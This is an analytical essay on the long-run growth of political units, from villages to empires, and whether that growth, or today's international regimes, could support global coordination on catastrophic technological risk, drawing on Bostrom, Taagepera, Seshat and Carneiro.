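# The growth of political scale and global coordination on catastrophic risk

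## The argument from growing political scale

Political scale is the territory and population that one independent political unit governs. It has grown over some five thousand years, from villages and city-states to states that span continents. More recently, states have also created shared institutions and laws, such as the European Union, the rules of world trade and the law of the sea. Some writers see this history as a movement towards humanity governing itself as a whole. If they are right, states may also come to deal jointly with dangers that no state can keep out alone, such as a new weapon or an engineered disease.

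In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "an overarching trend towards the emergence of higher levels of social organization". He traced it from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's multinational organizations, regional alliances and structures of international governance. "Extrapolation of this trend", he concluded, "points to the creation of a singleton." The passage is two sentences long and contains no measurements. Bostrom relies on Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999) for the history.

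Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also includes a case with no government, in which one self-enforcing moral code spreads to everyone because its followers give each other preferential treatment. A world government might not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. All singletons can solve global coordination problems by getting every actor to do its part in something none could achieve alone.

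Bostrom called it an open question whether Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, but judged it "more likely true than not", without setting a date. Besides the trend toward larger political scale, he argued that better surveillance could make a singleton easier to build, that one agency could gain a decisive technological lead, and that a catastrophe could win people over to the idea. He also said that cryptography might work against a singleton, because it makes strong central control harder.

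This argument does not claim that today's institutions are good enough. Bostrom described the League of Nations and the United Nations as "limited forms of world government" and as the most ambitious attempts so far. Fourteen years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he wrote more bluntly that the present world has "no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems", especially where vital national security interests are at stake. He saw a much faster and more robust trend towards states monitoring their own citizens than towards effective global governance. Bostrom therefore does not draw the reassuring conclusion from his own extrapolation, and anyone who does needs further premises.

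### Polities, states and the bodies above them

A polity is an independent political unit of any size. Seshat's *Code book*, the manual for a databank of past societies, applies the word to villages, chiefdoms, states and empires, whether they have a strong centre or are loose confederations. A self-governing village is a polity, but it stops being one when a kingdom absorbs it, even if the same people still live there.

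The state is the modern kind of polity, and it is distinguished by its sovereignty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the term's core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority here means a right to command and to be obeyed. It differs from power, the ability to make people do what they otherwise would not, and a government can have plenty of one and little of the other. Sovereignty also has an outward side, in that other states recognise that a state answers to no higher political authority, and they keep out of its affairs.

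A state can have supreme authority in some areas without having it in all. Many members of the European Union are sovereign in defence but not over their currencies or trade policies, which they run jointly with the Union's authorities under its law. The Union is the standard example of a supranational union, a body that member states have empowered to make some rules that bind even those members who disagree.

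An international regime is less than that, consisting of the agreed rules for one field, such as trade or the oceans, and the bodies that run them. The classic definition comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which defined regimes as sets of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific orders and prohibitions, and procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out collective choices. In trade, the belief that open markets enrich all sides would be a principle, and a ceiling on a particular tariff would be a rule. Parts of a regime may be unwritten. Krasner insisted that a regime must be more than a temporary arrangement that changes with every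 shift in power or interests. Following Robert Keohane, he distinguished regimes from agreements, which are often one-time deals.

World government is a single political authority over all people, with force to back its decisions. The international lawyer Richard Falk listed its minimum features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) reproduces: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means of enforcement, and some centralized leadership. The United Nations falls well short of this. Falk thought humane governance was both more likely and better without a world government.

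Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology does severe harm on a global scale, whether through use, misuse or accident. The threshold for severe harm is a matter of choice. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom defined the "devastation" of civilization as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. By his reckoning, that death toll is more than double the combined share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He set the threshold below extinction because people who value living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. The threshold is therefore the level of harm at which giving up some independence to prevent it starts to seem reasonable.

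### Size, ties and the ability to act together

Bostrom's list combines two trends, the growth of polities and the growth of ties between them. From bands to nation states, each entry is a larger polity than the one before. Regional alliances and multinational organizations are not polities, since their members remain independent, but ties between polities. Both polities and ties may well have grown, but evidence that one has grown doesn't show that the other has. *The Evolution of Geopolitics*, a comparative study of interacting societies from hunter-gatherers onwards, treats the networks and the polities within them as having each become larger and more complex.

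The parties' ability to act jointly on a given problem is a third thing, easily overlooked beside these two, and it is the one that matters when a danger has to be met. Even a huge polity can lack this ability, and independent polities can have it without any government above them. Seshat has separate entries for similar matters: a polity's territory, how far its centre controls the regions, and its relations with any polity above it. Seshat's *Variable Hierarchy* includes "nominal" among the degrees of central control, for cases where regional rulers pay only nominal allegiance.

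In the sixteenth century, Charles V ruled a large realm but could not enforce its laws. He united Castile, Aragon and the Netherlands, and as Holy Roman Emperor he also gained prerogatives over lands in Central Europe and the task of upholding Catholic orthodoxy there. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Empire's princes and nobles kept powers that he did not control. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg allowed the German princes to enforce their own faith in their territories, so Charles could not impose Catholic orthodoxy across the Empire.

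Under a strict definition, the Empire may not count as a state, because its head was not sovereign. China under the Zhou dynasty is a better example. Seshat describes it as a reasonably coherent state at first, but its centre gradually lost control over the regions, a change that a map of its outer border would not show.

Immanuel Kant, arguing against a universal monarchy in 1795, wrote that "the laws progressively lose their impact as the government increases its range". This is a conjecture, and better roads, telegraphs and computers may have made it less true since. Peter Turchin, a historian of empires, argues in *What Is Society?* that cooperation, above all among elites, holds a polity together, and that without it a polity collapses, however despotic it may be. On his account, a larger population gives a polity more people who must cooperate but does not make them do so.

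The same German lands, a century later, provide an example of small states keeping a common rule. For about 130 years before the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the most common breach of a European ruler's prerogatives was intervention by other rulers in religion. After the peace, such intervention became very rare, even though many of the rulers were lords of small territories and the Empire no longer seriously challenged the states' authority. Scholars dispute how much of this change Westphalia itself caused, and elements of hierarchy outlasted it. Still, the change in behaviour was striking, and it happened without merging the states into a bigger one.

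This example is limited evidence for two reasons. First, much the same rule had existed on paper since 1555, but disputes over the Augsburg settlement led to repeated wars, the last of which lasted thirty years. A tie between states can exist for generations before it changes what they do. Second, the rule that finally held only required each ruler to leave the others alone, a much smaller concession than letting foreign inspectors into one's laboratories. Success at one kind of joint action is weak evidence about another. Many members of the European Union, for example, pool their trade policy but keep control of their own defence.

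### The argument step by step

This section reconstructs the hopeful view as an explicit argument. The trend and the extrapolation come from Bostrom, and a reader would have to add the remaining steps to conclude that the world can handle its most dangerous technologies.

1. Over the long run, polities have become larger and fewer.
2. The causes of this growth still operate, and in time they lead to political organization on a world scale.
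3. Even short of that, states already bind themselves without a common government, through supranational unions, trade law and the law of the sea.
4. Catastrophic technological risk calls for coordination of the kind that these arrangements supply.
5. Therefore these arrangements suffice to deal with catastrophic technological risk.

Historians can check the claim that polities have grown against records of territory and population. The claim that the causes of this growth will carry it to world scale is a forecast, and here some writers go further than Bostrom. In 2003 the political scientist Alexander Wendt called a world state "inevitable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argues that states struggle for recognition as individuals do, and that their struggle will also lead to a shared identity and eventually a state. Technology pushes in this direction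 by making war more damaging and by letting people organise larger states. One can accept the historical claim and still reject the forecast, since the growth from villages to empires might stall at a few large blocs.

Nobody doubts that the ties described in the claim about unions, trade and the sea exist today. The doubtful part of the argument is the phrase "of the kind" in the fourth step, because states can coordinate well on one problem and badly on another. If trade law works because each side gains from the other's compliance and can retaliate when cheated, its success may not carry over to a field where a cheat gains a decisive weapon or a single accident harms everyone. The fourth step needs a field-by-field comparison of the problems, which a count of treaties in force cannot replace.

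The five steps also do not form a single chain. If present ties already provide the coordination that dangerous technology demands, the conclusion does not depend on the long history of growing polities. If they fall short, that history is a reason to expect better coordination later, but the conclusion then depends on whether it arrives in time. Holdouts and domestic opposition can delay an international agreement for decades, as Bostrom observed in 2019, while safeguards could be needed soon after a danger becomes clear, or even before.

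The conclusion has a strong reading, that existing institutions suffice as they are, and a weak reading, that they make sufficient coordination attainable because states could build what they need from what they have. People easily confuse the two, but the evidence for them differs. A single grave risk that no present institution controls would refute the strong reading but not the weak one.

Few of the writers involved defend the strong reading. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, comes closest. She argued in 2004 that networks of regulators, judges and legislators working across borders could govern the world's common problems without a global parliament. But she presented a fully networked order as better than "what we have today", thereby conceding that it did not yet exist. The political scientist Thomas Weiss found the current voluntary associations and networks "so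 obviously inadequate" that he asked whether effective governance is possible without some global supranational institutions. Slaughter and Weiss disagree about the remedy, but both consider the existing arrangements insufficient.

Nuclear weapons show why the weak reading is harder to dismiss, since states have coordinated on them but failed at the most obvious task, disarmament. Bostrom partly credits international treaties and nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He also points out that the two superpowers lived in fear of annihilation for decades and agreed that the threat was real, yet managed only limited disarmament.

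The weak reading still needs a definite sense of "attainable." If the word means only that sufficient coordination is possible, almost anyone can agree and nothing follows for policy. It has to mean that states could achieve that coordination before the technology in question does its damage, starting from their existing unions and regimes and taking steps they have some motive to take.

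## How much political units have grown

People lived in independent bands and villages for almost all of their past, according to the anthropologist Robert Carneiro in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970). Villages began to join into larger units only around 5000 BC. Every polity larger than a village, from a chiefdom of ten villages to the British Empire, has appeared in the seven thousand years since.

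### From village to empire

Carneiro described the stages of this growth in a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*. The Kuikuru of central Brazil, whom he first visited in 1953, lived in a single, politically independent village of about 145 people. Such villages split once they reached a certain size, so population growth produced more political units rather than larger ones.

A chiefdom begins when a paramount chief gains permanent control over several villages. A simple chiefdom has one layer of authority above the village, as on the Polynesian island of Futuna, which had about ten villages. In a compound chiefdom, the paramount chief has conquered other chiefdoms and rules through their leaders. Carneiro's example is Coosa, in what is now northern Georgia, one of the largest chiefdoms in the region when the Spanish arrived in the sixteenth century. The conquered chiefs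 there kept their posts and looked for a chance to break away. One of them stopped paying tribute, and the chief of Coosa asked visiting Spaniards to help bring him back under control. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia about half a century later, avoided this problem by replacing conquered chiefs with his own brothers and sons.

In a state, permanent departments take over the work that individual specialists did for a chief. An empire is a state that also rules other polities. The Inca Empire had about ten million people, roughly 70,000 times as many as the Kuikuru village. Rein Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) estimates that the empire grew from 50,000 square kilometres in 1438 to two million in 1527. The Spanish had destroyed it by 1535.

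These stages classify societies but do not date them. The Kuikuru, for example, still lived in an independent village four centuries after the Inca Empire fell. Anthropologists also disagree about how useful such classifications are. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* recounts the criticism that an older scheme of bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states forces widely varied societies into four categories that no set of criteria cleanly separates. The labels matter little here, because historians can estimate a polity's territory and population without them.

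### How many polities there were

Carneiro estimated that about half a million independent political units existed around 1500 BC, more than at any other time. By his count, 193 were left in 2005. Villages kept splitting, but larger polities absorbed them faster than new ones formed.

The number of polities had risen for thousands of years before this decline. Taagepera cites a 1978 paper in which Carneiro estimated that it grew from below 200,000 around 9000 BC to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. All these figures are rough, since nobody recorded the villages. Taagepera thought there might have been a million polities just before the first states. He reasoned that the world then had about 14 million people, and that families, tribes and villages might each have controlled some 100 square kilometres, with ten people in each such area.

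*More People, Fewer States* (2024), which Taagepera later wrote with Miroslav Nemčok, gives a much lower starting number. Its opening chapter describes a decline from tens of thousands of tribes and states to a few hundred over 5,000 years. Estimates of the starting number differ by a factor of ten or more, probably in large part because families, villages and tribes are very different units to count. The present number, about two hundred, is much more certain, and the decline is steep on any of these estimates.

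A plain count has another weakness, which is that it gives Monaco the same weight as China. Taagepera therefore used a measure from the study of party systems, the effective number:

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

N is the square of the world's total land area, A, divided by the sum of the squares of the individual polities' areas, Aᵢ. If a single polity holds all the land, N is 1. If several polities have equal shares, N is the number of polities.

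Taagepera gives the example of four units with shares of 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent. The squares of these shares (2,025, 841, 441 and 25) add up to 3,332, and dividing 100², or 10,000, by that sum gives 3.0. By this measure the four are as fragmented as three equal units, because the smallest adds almost nothing to the sum. Very different sets of shares can produce the same value. Seven units with shares of 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 per cent also give 3.0, although the largest controls more than half of the total.

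Squaring the shares is useful for ancient history, where little is known about small polities. Someone who knew only the two largest of those seven shares could still place N between 2.8 and 3.2.

### Three jumps in territory

In Taagepera's series, the effective number of political units, measured by area, fell from a rough estimate of a million to 24 in 1995. Along the way, it dropped when empires grew and rose again when they broke up.

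| Period | At imperial peaks | During breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 to 650 BC | about 10,000 | at times above 100,000 |
| 500 BC to AD 1600 | from about 600 down to 30 | close to 1,000 |
| Since 1800 | 9 (in 1925) | below 30 |

The first jump came in Egypt around 3000 BC. Until then, no known polity was much larger than 10,000 square kilometres, the size of the biggest Egyptian districts. The kingdoms of Upper and Lower Egypt were about ten times as large and, once united, they covered 250,000 square kilometres. Over the next 2,500 years, the largest polity, most often Egypt, held no more than about 1 per cent of the world's land.

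Another jump came between 650 and 500 BC. No earlier polity had exceeded 1.1 million square kilometres, and since then the largest has always held at least 2.3 million. Achaemenid Persia reached 5.5 million, and the Mongol Empire later reached 24 million. Growth between these peaks was uneven. In the late 1100s the largest polity, the Jurchen empire in northern China, had less than half the territory Persia had ruled seventeen centuries earlier.

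Taagepera placed a third jump around AD 1600 but said it was "not yet quite certain". The British Empire set a new record of 35 million square kilometres, about a quarter of the world's land, but this step was no greater than the one from the Islamic Caliphate to the Mongols. His main evidence for a third jump is what happened when empires broke up. Earlier breakdowns had sent the effective number back towards 1,000, whereas the end of the European colonial empires left it below 30. Some of the former colonies are enormous, and six of the fifteen largest polities in history exist today: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia.

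The 2024 book keeps the three phases but moves the last boundary. In the chapter *Empires*, Taagepera and Nemčok list 98 major empires, 20 of them from 3000 to 600 BC, 66 from 600 BC to AD 1800, and 12 since then. They name the phases Runner, Rider and Engineer, after the breakthroughs in message speed that they believe started each one. Moving the boundary by two centuries fits Taagepera's earlier doubts, since a sharp break would have been easier to date.

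N rose from 9 in 1925 to 24 in 1995, partly because one very large state shrank. The last part of the rise, from 19 in 1990 to 24, came from the Soviet breakup, which reduced the Moscow-centred state from 22.3 to 17.1 million square kilometres. The squares of these two figures are 497 and 292, and this difference is enough to produce almost the whole change from 19 to 24. When N is this low, a change in the size of one very large polity can affect it more than the creation of a dozen small states, so the rise since 1925 does not mean that fifteen important states were added.

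Taagepera also fitted a curve to the whole series:

N = 1300e^(−0.0019t)

Here t is the year AD, with years BC as negative numbers. The curve falls by about 0.19 per cent a year, which halves the effective number roughly every 365 years. Its r² is 0.90, so it accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the series. This is limited evidence for this particular curve, because many steadily falling curves would fit fairly well to a series that runs from a million down to two dozen.

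The observed values lie in a wide band around the curve, up to a factor of ten on either side. For 1925, the curve gives about 33, while Taagepera's own figure is 9. The curve summarises millennia well but is a poor guide to any one century. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024), Taagepera and Nemčok warn that the number and size of states have often changed thoroughly within a hundred years.

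### The series by population

Applying the same formula to population instead of land area gives weaker evidence of a continuing trend. By population, the effective number fell from about 1,000 before the first states to about 5 around AD 100, in the time of Rome and Han China. It has had no lasting trend since then: it was again about 5 after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995. The jump around 600 BC appears in this series too, but the one around 1600 does not. An exponential curve also fits less well, with an r² of 0.68. The data are weaker because Taagepera had to combine uncertain borders with uncertain population estimates.

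China explains much of the pattern. Its present territory held about 35 per cent of humanity in AD 200 and 37 per cent in 1800. When one polity has 37 per cent of the world's people, the effective number of polities cannot exceed about 7, no matter how the rest of the world is divided. By 1995 China's share had fallen to 21 per cent because populations elsewhere had grown faster, so part of the rise in the effective number did not come from states breaking up.

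Taagepera expected the two series to move together. Large polities tend to form where people live, so he assumed that the number by population would lie somewhere between 1 and the number by area. He had no reason to favour either limit, so he took their geometric mean, the square root of the number by area. The two fitted curves come close to this rule over the full 5,000 years, and the 2024 book retains it as a "square root law". The rule was far off in 1995, however, when the number by area was 24. It gives a number by population of about 5, but the actual figure was 15.

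Governments today rule populations that no ancient ruler could have governed, but measured by share of world population, humanity is no less divided among them than it was under Rome and the Han in AD 100. Tang China had about 50 million people in 800, roughly 23 per cent of the world's 220 million. China in 1995 had a slightly smaller share but more than twenty times as many people.

### Larger but no more durable

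Polities have not become longer-lasting as they have grown. Taagepera measured a polity's duration as the time it spent above half of its stable maximum size. The median was 130 years for the 78 large polities that had run their full course, with no trend over five millennia. Only sixteen lasted 300 years or more. Polities that expanded slowly tended to last a little longer, but the correlation was weak.

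Later studies give somewhat different figures. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* (2024), another chapter of the book with Nemčok, gives a duration of 180 years for the top empires and 100 when lesser but still major states are included. It again finds no change in duration over time. Stefano Ciliberti, in *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), used a different database of 168 empires and found a median of 210 years and a mean of 298. His figures are higher at least partly because he counted each empire's whole lifespan, including the years when it was small.

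Ciliberti also found that the lifespans fit an exponential distribution. If this is right, an empire's chance of collapsing in a given year does not depend on its age. With a mean lifespan of 298 years, that chance would be about one in 300. Samuel Arbesman had found the same pattern in 2011 among 41 ancient empires. Ciliberti notes that his statistical test did not rule out this distribution, but that this does not prove it is correct.

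Political scale has therefore grown through a succession of polities, rather than through a few that survived and kept adding territory. According to Taagepera and Nemčok, five empires expanded remarkably to record size, one after another: Old Egypt, Achaemenid Persia, the Caliphate, the Mongol Empire and Britain. None of them kept its territory. Other polities later surpassed the first four, and Britain's record still stands. Large states could have become more durable recently without affecting Taagepera's median, because it leaves out those that still exist. Russia, for example, had already spent 330 years above half its maximum size by his count.

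### Atlas colours, deserts and separate continents

Taagepera treated each patch of one colour in a historical atlas as a polity, rather than trying to define the term in a way that would hold for 5,000 years. He argued that atlases agree fairly well with each other, and that relying on them limited his ability to adjust the data to suit his model.

A patch of colour on a map implies uniform control, which many rulers lacked. Ciliberti cites the historian Susan Reynolds, who warned against assuming that the many different polities called empires were alike. Before modern times, sovereignty was often overlapping or negotiated, and many rulers depended on allies and client states at the edges of their realms. Taagepera's tables show that in 885 the Caliphate controlled 1.8 million square kilometres but had formal suzerainty over 8.3 million. Because the formula squares areas, using the larger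 figure would multiply the Caliphate's weight by about twenty. Taagepera used the smaller one, and he left the medieval German Empire out of his main tables because its feudal organization made the emperor's realm hard to measure.

Errors of this size cannot account for a fall from hundreds of thousands to a few dozen. But they could easily distort a comparison between neighbouring centuries, and they are another reason for caution about the third jump.

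Empty land is a more serious problem for the series by area. Taagepera acknowledged that many record-breaking expansions took in land where hardly anyone lived, such as the steppe under the Mongols, and the Australian desert and Canadian tundra under Britain. According to *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations* (2024), Russia has 9 people per square kilometre, against a world average of 60 and nearly 500 in India. Yet Russia, with less than 3 per cent of the world's people, contributes about two fifths of the sum of squares behind the 1995 figure of 24. Much of the modern world's apparent concentration by area is therefore control over forest, ice and desert. The series by population avoids this distortion, and in that series concentration stopped rising around AD 100.

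Taagepera assumed that people in areas left blank on old maps belonged to small polities, some as small as a single family with its own piece of land. The figure of a million polities depends on this assumption, which no historical record could confirm.

He also treated the whole world outside Antarctica as one system from 3000 BC onwards, although for most of that time the Americas and Australia had almost no contact with the other continents. He argued that a badly mistaken assumption would have spoiled the fit of his curve. This defence is weak, because empires growing separately on several continents could produce much the same curve when their areas are added together.

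Total land area is the same in every period, so the effective number of polities by area can fall only when the sum of the squared areas rises. The series therefore tracks the absolute size of large polities, whether or not they knew of each other. It is misleading as a measure of how divided a single political arena was, since Egypt in 2500 BC, for example, was not competing with a hundred thousand rivals across the globe.

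*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, by the sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues, avoided the problem by studying a single network of interacting polities, beginning with Mesopotamia and Egypt. They looked for "upsweeps", in which the largest polity at least doubles the old record and the new size becomes normal. They found five: one in the age of Akkad and Egypt, one that began with Assyria and Persia, and then an Islamic, a Mongol and a modern one. The Mongol case fits their definition poorly, since they describe the conquest as brief and followed by a trough. Their figures for area come from Taagepera, so the study is not independent evidence of growth, but it shows that the growth remains when the other continents are left out.

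### Size and institutions

Other evidence supports the trend. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) coded the level of political integration in 289 archaeological traditions and found that it had increased. The Seshat databank provides the most detailed test and also shows what else changed as polities grew.

For *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues divided the world into ten regions and picked three places in each: one where centralized societies had appeared early, one where they had appeared late, and one in between. At hundred-year intervals from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900, they recorded every identifiable polity that had held each place, 414 in all. Choosing places this way kept the sample from consisting only of famous empires.

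For each polity they collected 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics. Three measure size (population, territory and the population of the largest town). The other six are levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, types of literature, and money. The government score, for example, depends on whether a polity had professional soldiers, full-time officials, judges and courts.

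Turchin and colleagues had expected two separate patterns, one for size and hierarchy and perhaps another for the remaining institutions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of variables that accounts for the most variation. A single component accounted for 77 per cent of it, and all nine characteristics contributed about equally. Correlations between pairs of characteristics ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. Larger polities generally had more officials, more record-keeping and more developed money.

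The researchers then checked whether the pattern held everywhere by predicting each region's polities from data on the rest of the world. A score of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America and 0.70 for East Asia but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The weakest results tended to come from regions with few polities to predict, so they may reflect a shortage of data more than real exceptions. Missing data are a problem throughout the dataset. About 3,700 of the 21,000 data points had no usable evidence, and the researchers filled these gaps with ranges of plausible values.

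Turchin and colleagues interpret the component as a measure of the roles, institutions and technologies that let large numbers of people act in a politically unified way. It is a closer measure of the ability to act together than territory is, but still an indirect one. Seshat's coders could often establish that a polity had judges or a bureaucracy, but it is much harder to tell from the same sources whether distant provinces obeyed them. The list of variables also favours the kind of complexity that states have, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not capture the intricacy of some Aboriginal Australian societies' marriage rules.

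Complexity, like territory, grew unevenly. Many places changed little for long periods and then suddenly became more complex, and most also had declines, some of them dramatic. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) analysed 271 societies from an improved version of the data and found that they fall into two broad groups. This suggests that societies did not usually stay in the middle of the scale for long.

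Institutions could outlast the polities that used them. In the Italian area of the sample, people had writing and coins before Rome's great expansion and kept both after Rome fell. Turchin and colleagues suggest that such institutions, when they survived, made it easier for a later polity to return to the earlier scale. This would help explain why complexity kept rising over the long run even though the empires did not last.

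## Why political units grew, and whether the same causes work worldwide

Carneiro divided theories of the state's origin into voluntaristic theories, which hold that communities gave up their independence because they expected to benefit, and coercive theories, which hold that others forced them to. If political units grew mainly because the strong absorbed the weak, the process may stop at the borders of nuclear powers, whereas growth through mutual gain might continue beyond them.

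### Conquest where the defeated cannot flee

Carneiro thought coercion created states, but that war alone could not explain them, since villages had fought in many places where no state ever appeared. He therefore looked for what the places where early states arose had in common. The valleys of the Nile, the Indus, and the Tigris and Euphrates, the Valley of Mexico, and the valleys of Peru differ in altitude, rainfall and soil, but in each, mountains, sea or desert hemmed in the farmland, a condition he called environmental circumscription.

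He explained its effect by comparing Amazonia with coastal Peru. Even in a fairly crowded part of Amazonia, villages lay at least 10 or 15 miles apart, with forest between them. They fought often over revenge, women and prestige, but seldom over land. A beaten village could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before. Many did so to escape further attacks, so war scattered the villages and kept them independent.

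On the Peruvian coast, each river valley had the sea in front, mountains behind and desert on both sides. Villages there also split as they grew, until they had filled all the land that was easy to farm. They were probably fighting over land even before they began to irrigate systematically. Terraces and canals added fields, but the population grew faster, and wars became more frequent and more intense. A defeated village now had nowhere to go. If the victors let it stay, it had to grow extra food to pay them tribute, and sometimes they absorbed it outright. Chiefdoms formed in this way and conquered one another until the strongest ruled a whole valley. The new rulers put men who had distinguished themselves in war in charge of the conquered land, and these men became part of an upper class that lived off the tribute. Carneiro called this reconstruction "admittedly inferential".

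Four decades later, in *The Circumscription Theory*, Carneiro (2012) decided that the name was something of a misnomer. The Olmec and the Maya had built large chiefdoms, if not states, without enclosing barriers, so enclosure could not be essential. He now argued that it sped up state formation, much as a pressure cooker boils water faster than an open pot. Rich soil or good fishing could also draw people in until neighbours blocked each other's way. Some villages at the edge could still leave, and he thought this was why states took longer to appear in places like western Europe. He also argued that the desert enclosed Egypt more tightly than Mesopotamia, and that Egypt united earlier and stayed united longer, but the two differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that enclosure made the difference.

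He also changed his mind about the first step, and no longer believed that most chiefdoms began when one village conquered the next. More often, he thought, allied villages gave a war leader sweeping powers that lapsed when the fighting stopped. Where wars were frequent enough, the leader gathered loyal warriors, whose support let him keep his powers in peacetime.

This revision removed part of the disagreement with his critics. Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, compared the aims of war in 166 societies. Only one of the 72 societies without any authority above the local community fought to subjugate people or territory, compared with nine of the 11 most centralised societies. Independent communities mostly fought for plunder. Zinkina and colleagues concluded that conquest was more a result of chiefdoms and states than their cause.

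The figures support this less than they appear to, because a village that subjugates its neighbours becomes the centre of a chiefdom and no longer counts as an independent community. Few independent communities would therefore be conquerors, whichever theory is right. The New Guinea Highlands are a bigger problem for Carneiro's theory. According to Zinkina and colleagues, people there farmed densely settled, hemmed-in land for five or six thousand years and fought intensively, yet they seem to have formed no chiefdoms.

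Stocker and Xiao (2019), in *Early State Formation*, reject the whole idea of enclosure. They point out that Aztec migrants and armies walked over the mountains around the Basin of Mexico, and argue that abundant fish and other wild food better explain where people gathered in large numbers. But Carneiro's argument requires only that a village of farmers could not make a living in a desert, even if people could cross it. Their stronger objection is that he named no archaeological sites for the early states of Mexico and China.

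### Competition between groups

Carneiro's theory mostly concerns the first states. Turchin and the theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets proposed a more general mechanism that could also explain the later empires. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* notes that their work draws on multilevel selection, the idea that evolution acts on whole groups as well as on the individuals within them. One leader can deal directly with only so many people, so a society outgrows the village by adding layers of command, with a chief over the village heads and perhaps a king over the chiefs. With each added layer, the communities below lose some freedom and have to support those above, which gives them a reason to break away. Under intense warfare, larger groups beat smaller ones, so the advantage of size outweighs these losses, but when warfare eases, polities tend to break up.

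*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates this mechanism in the Old World. The model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the historical data on large societies, but only 16 per cent without the spread of military technology. Such a simulation can show that war could have produced the observed pattern, but other causes might have produced it too.

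*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) directly compared rival theories using Seshat's records of 373 societies in 35 regions. It used 17 variables to represent the main theories. For example, irrigation, public works and markets represented shared benefit, social stratification represented class conflict, and the variety of weapons and defences represented war between polities. The study then predicted each society's scale, levels of hierarchy and specialisation of government from conditions a century earlier, including the society's earlier score on the same measure. The time lag matters because a plain correlation would not show whether being well armed helps societies grow or growth leads them to acquire more arms.

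The researchers tried more than 100,000 combinations of variables and ranked them by the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards accurate predictions and penalises extra variables. The joint spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect on all three outcomes. Productive farming and a long history of farming also helped, but farming was not enough by itself. In 23 per cent of the regions where it was common by 500 BC, no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres arose before 1500. Irrigation, public works and markets had no reliable effect. The best models that combined farming with shared benefit scored between 23 and 63 points worse than the best model overall, and a model that is 10 points worse has essentially no support.

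Hawaii is a small-scale example. At least four chiefdoms ruled the islands before James Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Soon after Western weapons became available, one of the rulers, Kamehameha I, used them to unite the archipelago.

The result for cavalry cannot be attributed to war alone, however, because horses carry messengers and officials as well as soldiers. Taagepera and Nemčok attribute the jump in the size of empires at about this time to faster messages rather than better fighting. Iron also made better farm tools. The test can show that large states tended to follow the arrival of horses and iron, but it is less able to show which of their uses mattered. Its other measure of war, the variety of weapons and defences, had a clear effect on hierarchy and government but not on scale.

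In the model developed by Turchin and colleagues, a new military technology raises the scale that societies can reach. Societies grow towards that level over some centuries and then fluctuate around it, although their scale keeps rising slowly the longer they have farmed. The researchers see this pattern in Eurasia between the spread of cavalry and the arrival of gunpowder, though the Mongol Empire far exceeded any such ceiling. They did not find a force that makes polities grow without end. On this account, the past trend reflects several separate inventions, and extending it into the future assumes another with the same effect.

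### Governing at a distance

A conqueror also has to keep what he has won. In *Modeling the Evolution of Bureaucracy* (2014), the archaeologist Charles Spencer starts with a chief whose authority is undivided. If the chief sends a deputy to run a distant district, the deputy holds almost all of the chief's powers there and can easily rebel. The chief therefore does best to rule everything himself, which limits him to places that he or a messenger can reach and return from in a day, about 25 to 30 kilometres away on foot. A state can govern a larger area by dividing authority into narrow offices. An official who may collect taxes but commands no soldiers would struggle to start a revolt, so a ruler can safely post him far away.

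If this is right, state institutions should appear at about the same time as expansion beyond a day's round trip. The usual view was that states formed first and expanded much later. Spencer (2010), in *Territorial expansion and primary state formation*, examined six areas where states arose without an earlier state to copy, and found that state institutions and expansion appeared together. His own excavations concern Monte Albán, the capital of the Zapotec state in southern Mexico. A royal palace and a multi-room temple at a nearby centre date from between 300 and 100 BC, when the capital had grown to about 17,000 people.

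The dating is open to question. *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* also places the Zapotec state between 300 and 100 BC, but puts its rapid territorial expansion in the following three centuries. Expansion could have begun earlier on a smaller scale, so this does not refute Spencer, but it weakens the evidence that the state formed and expanded at the same time.

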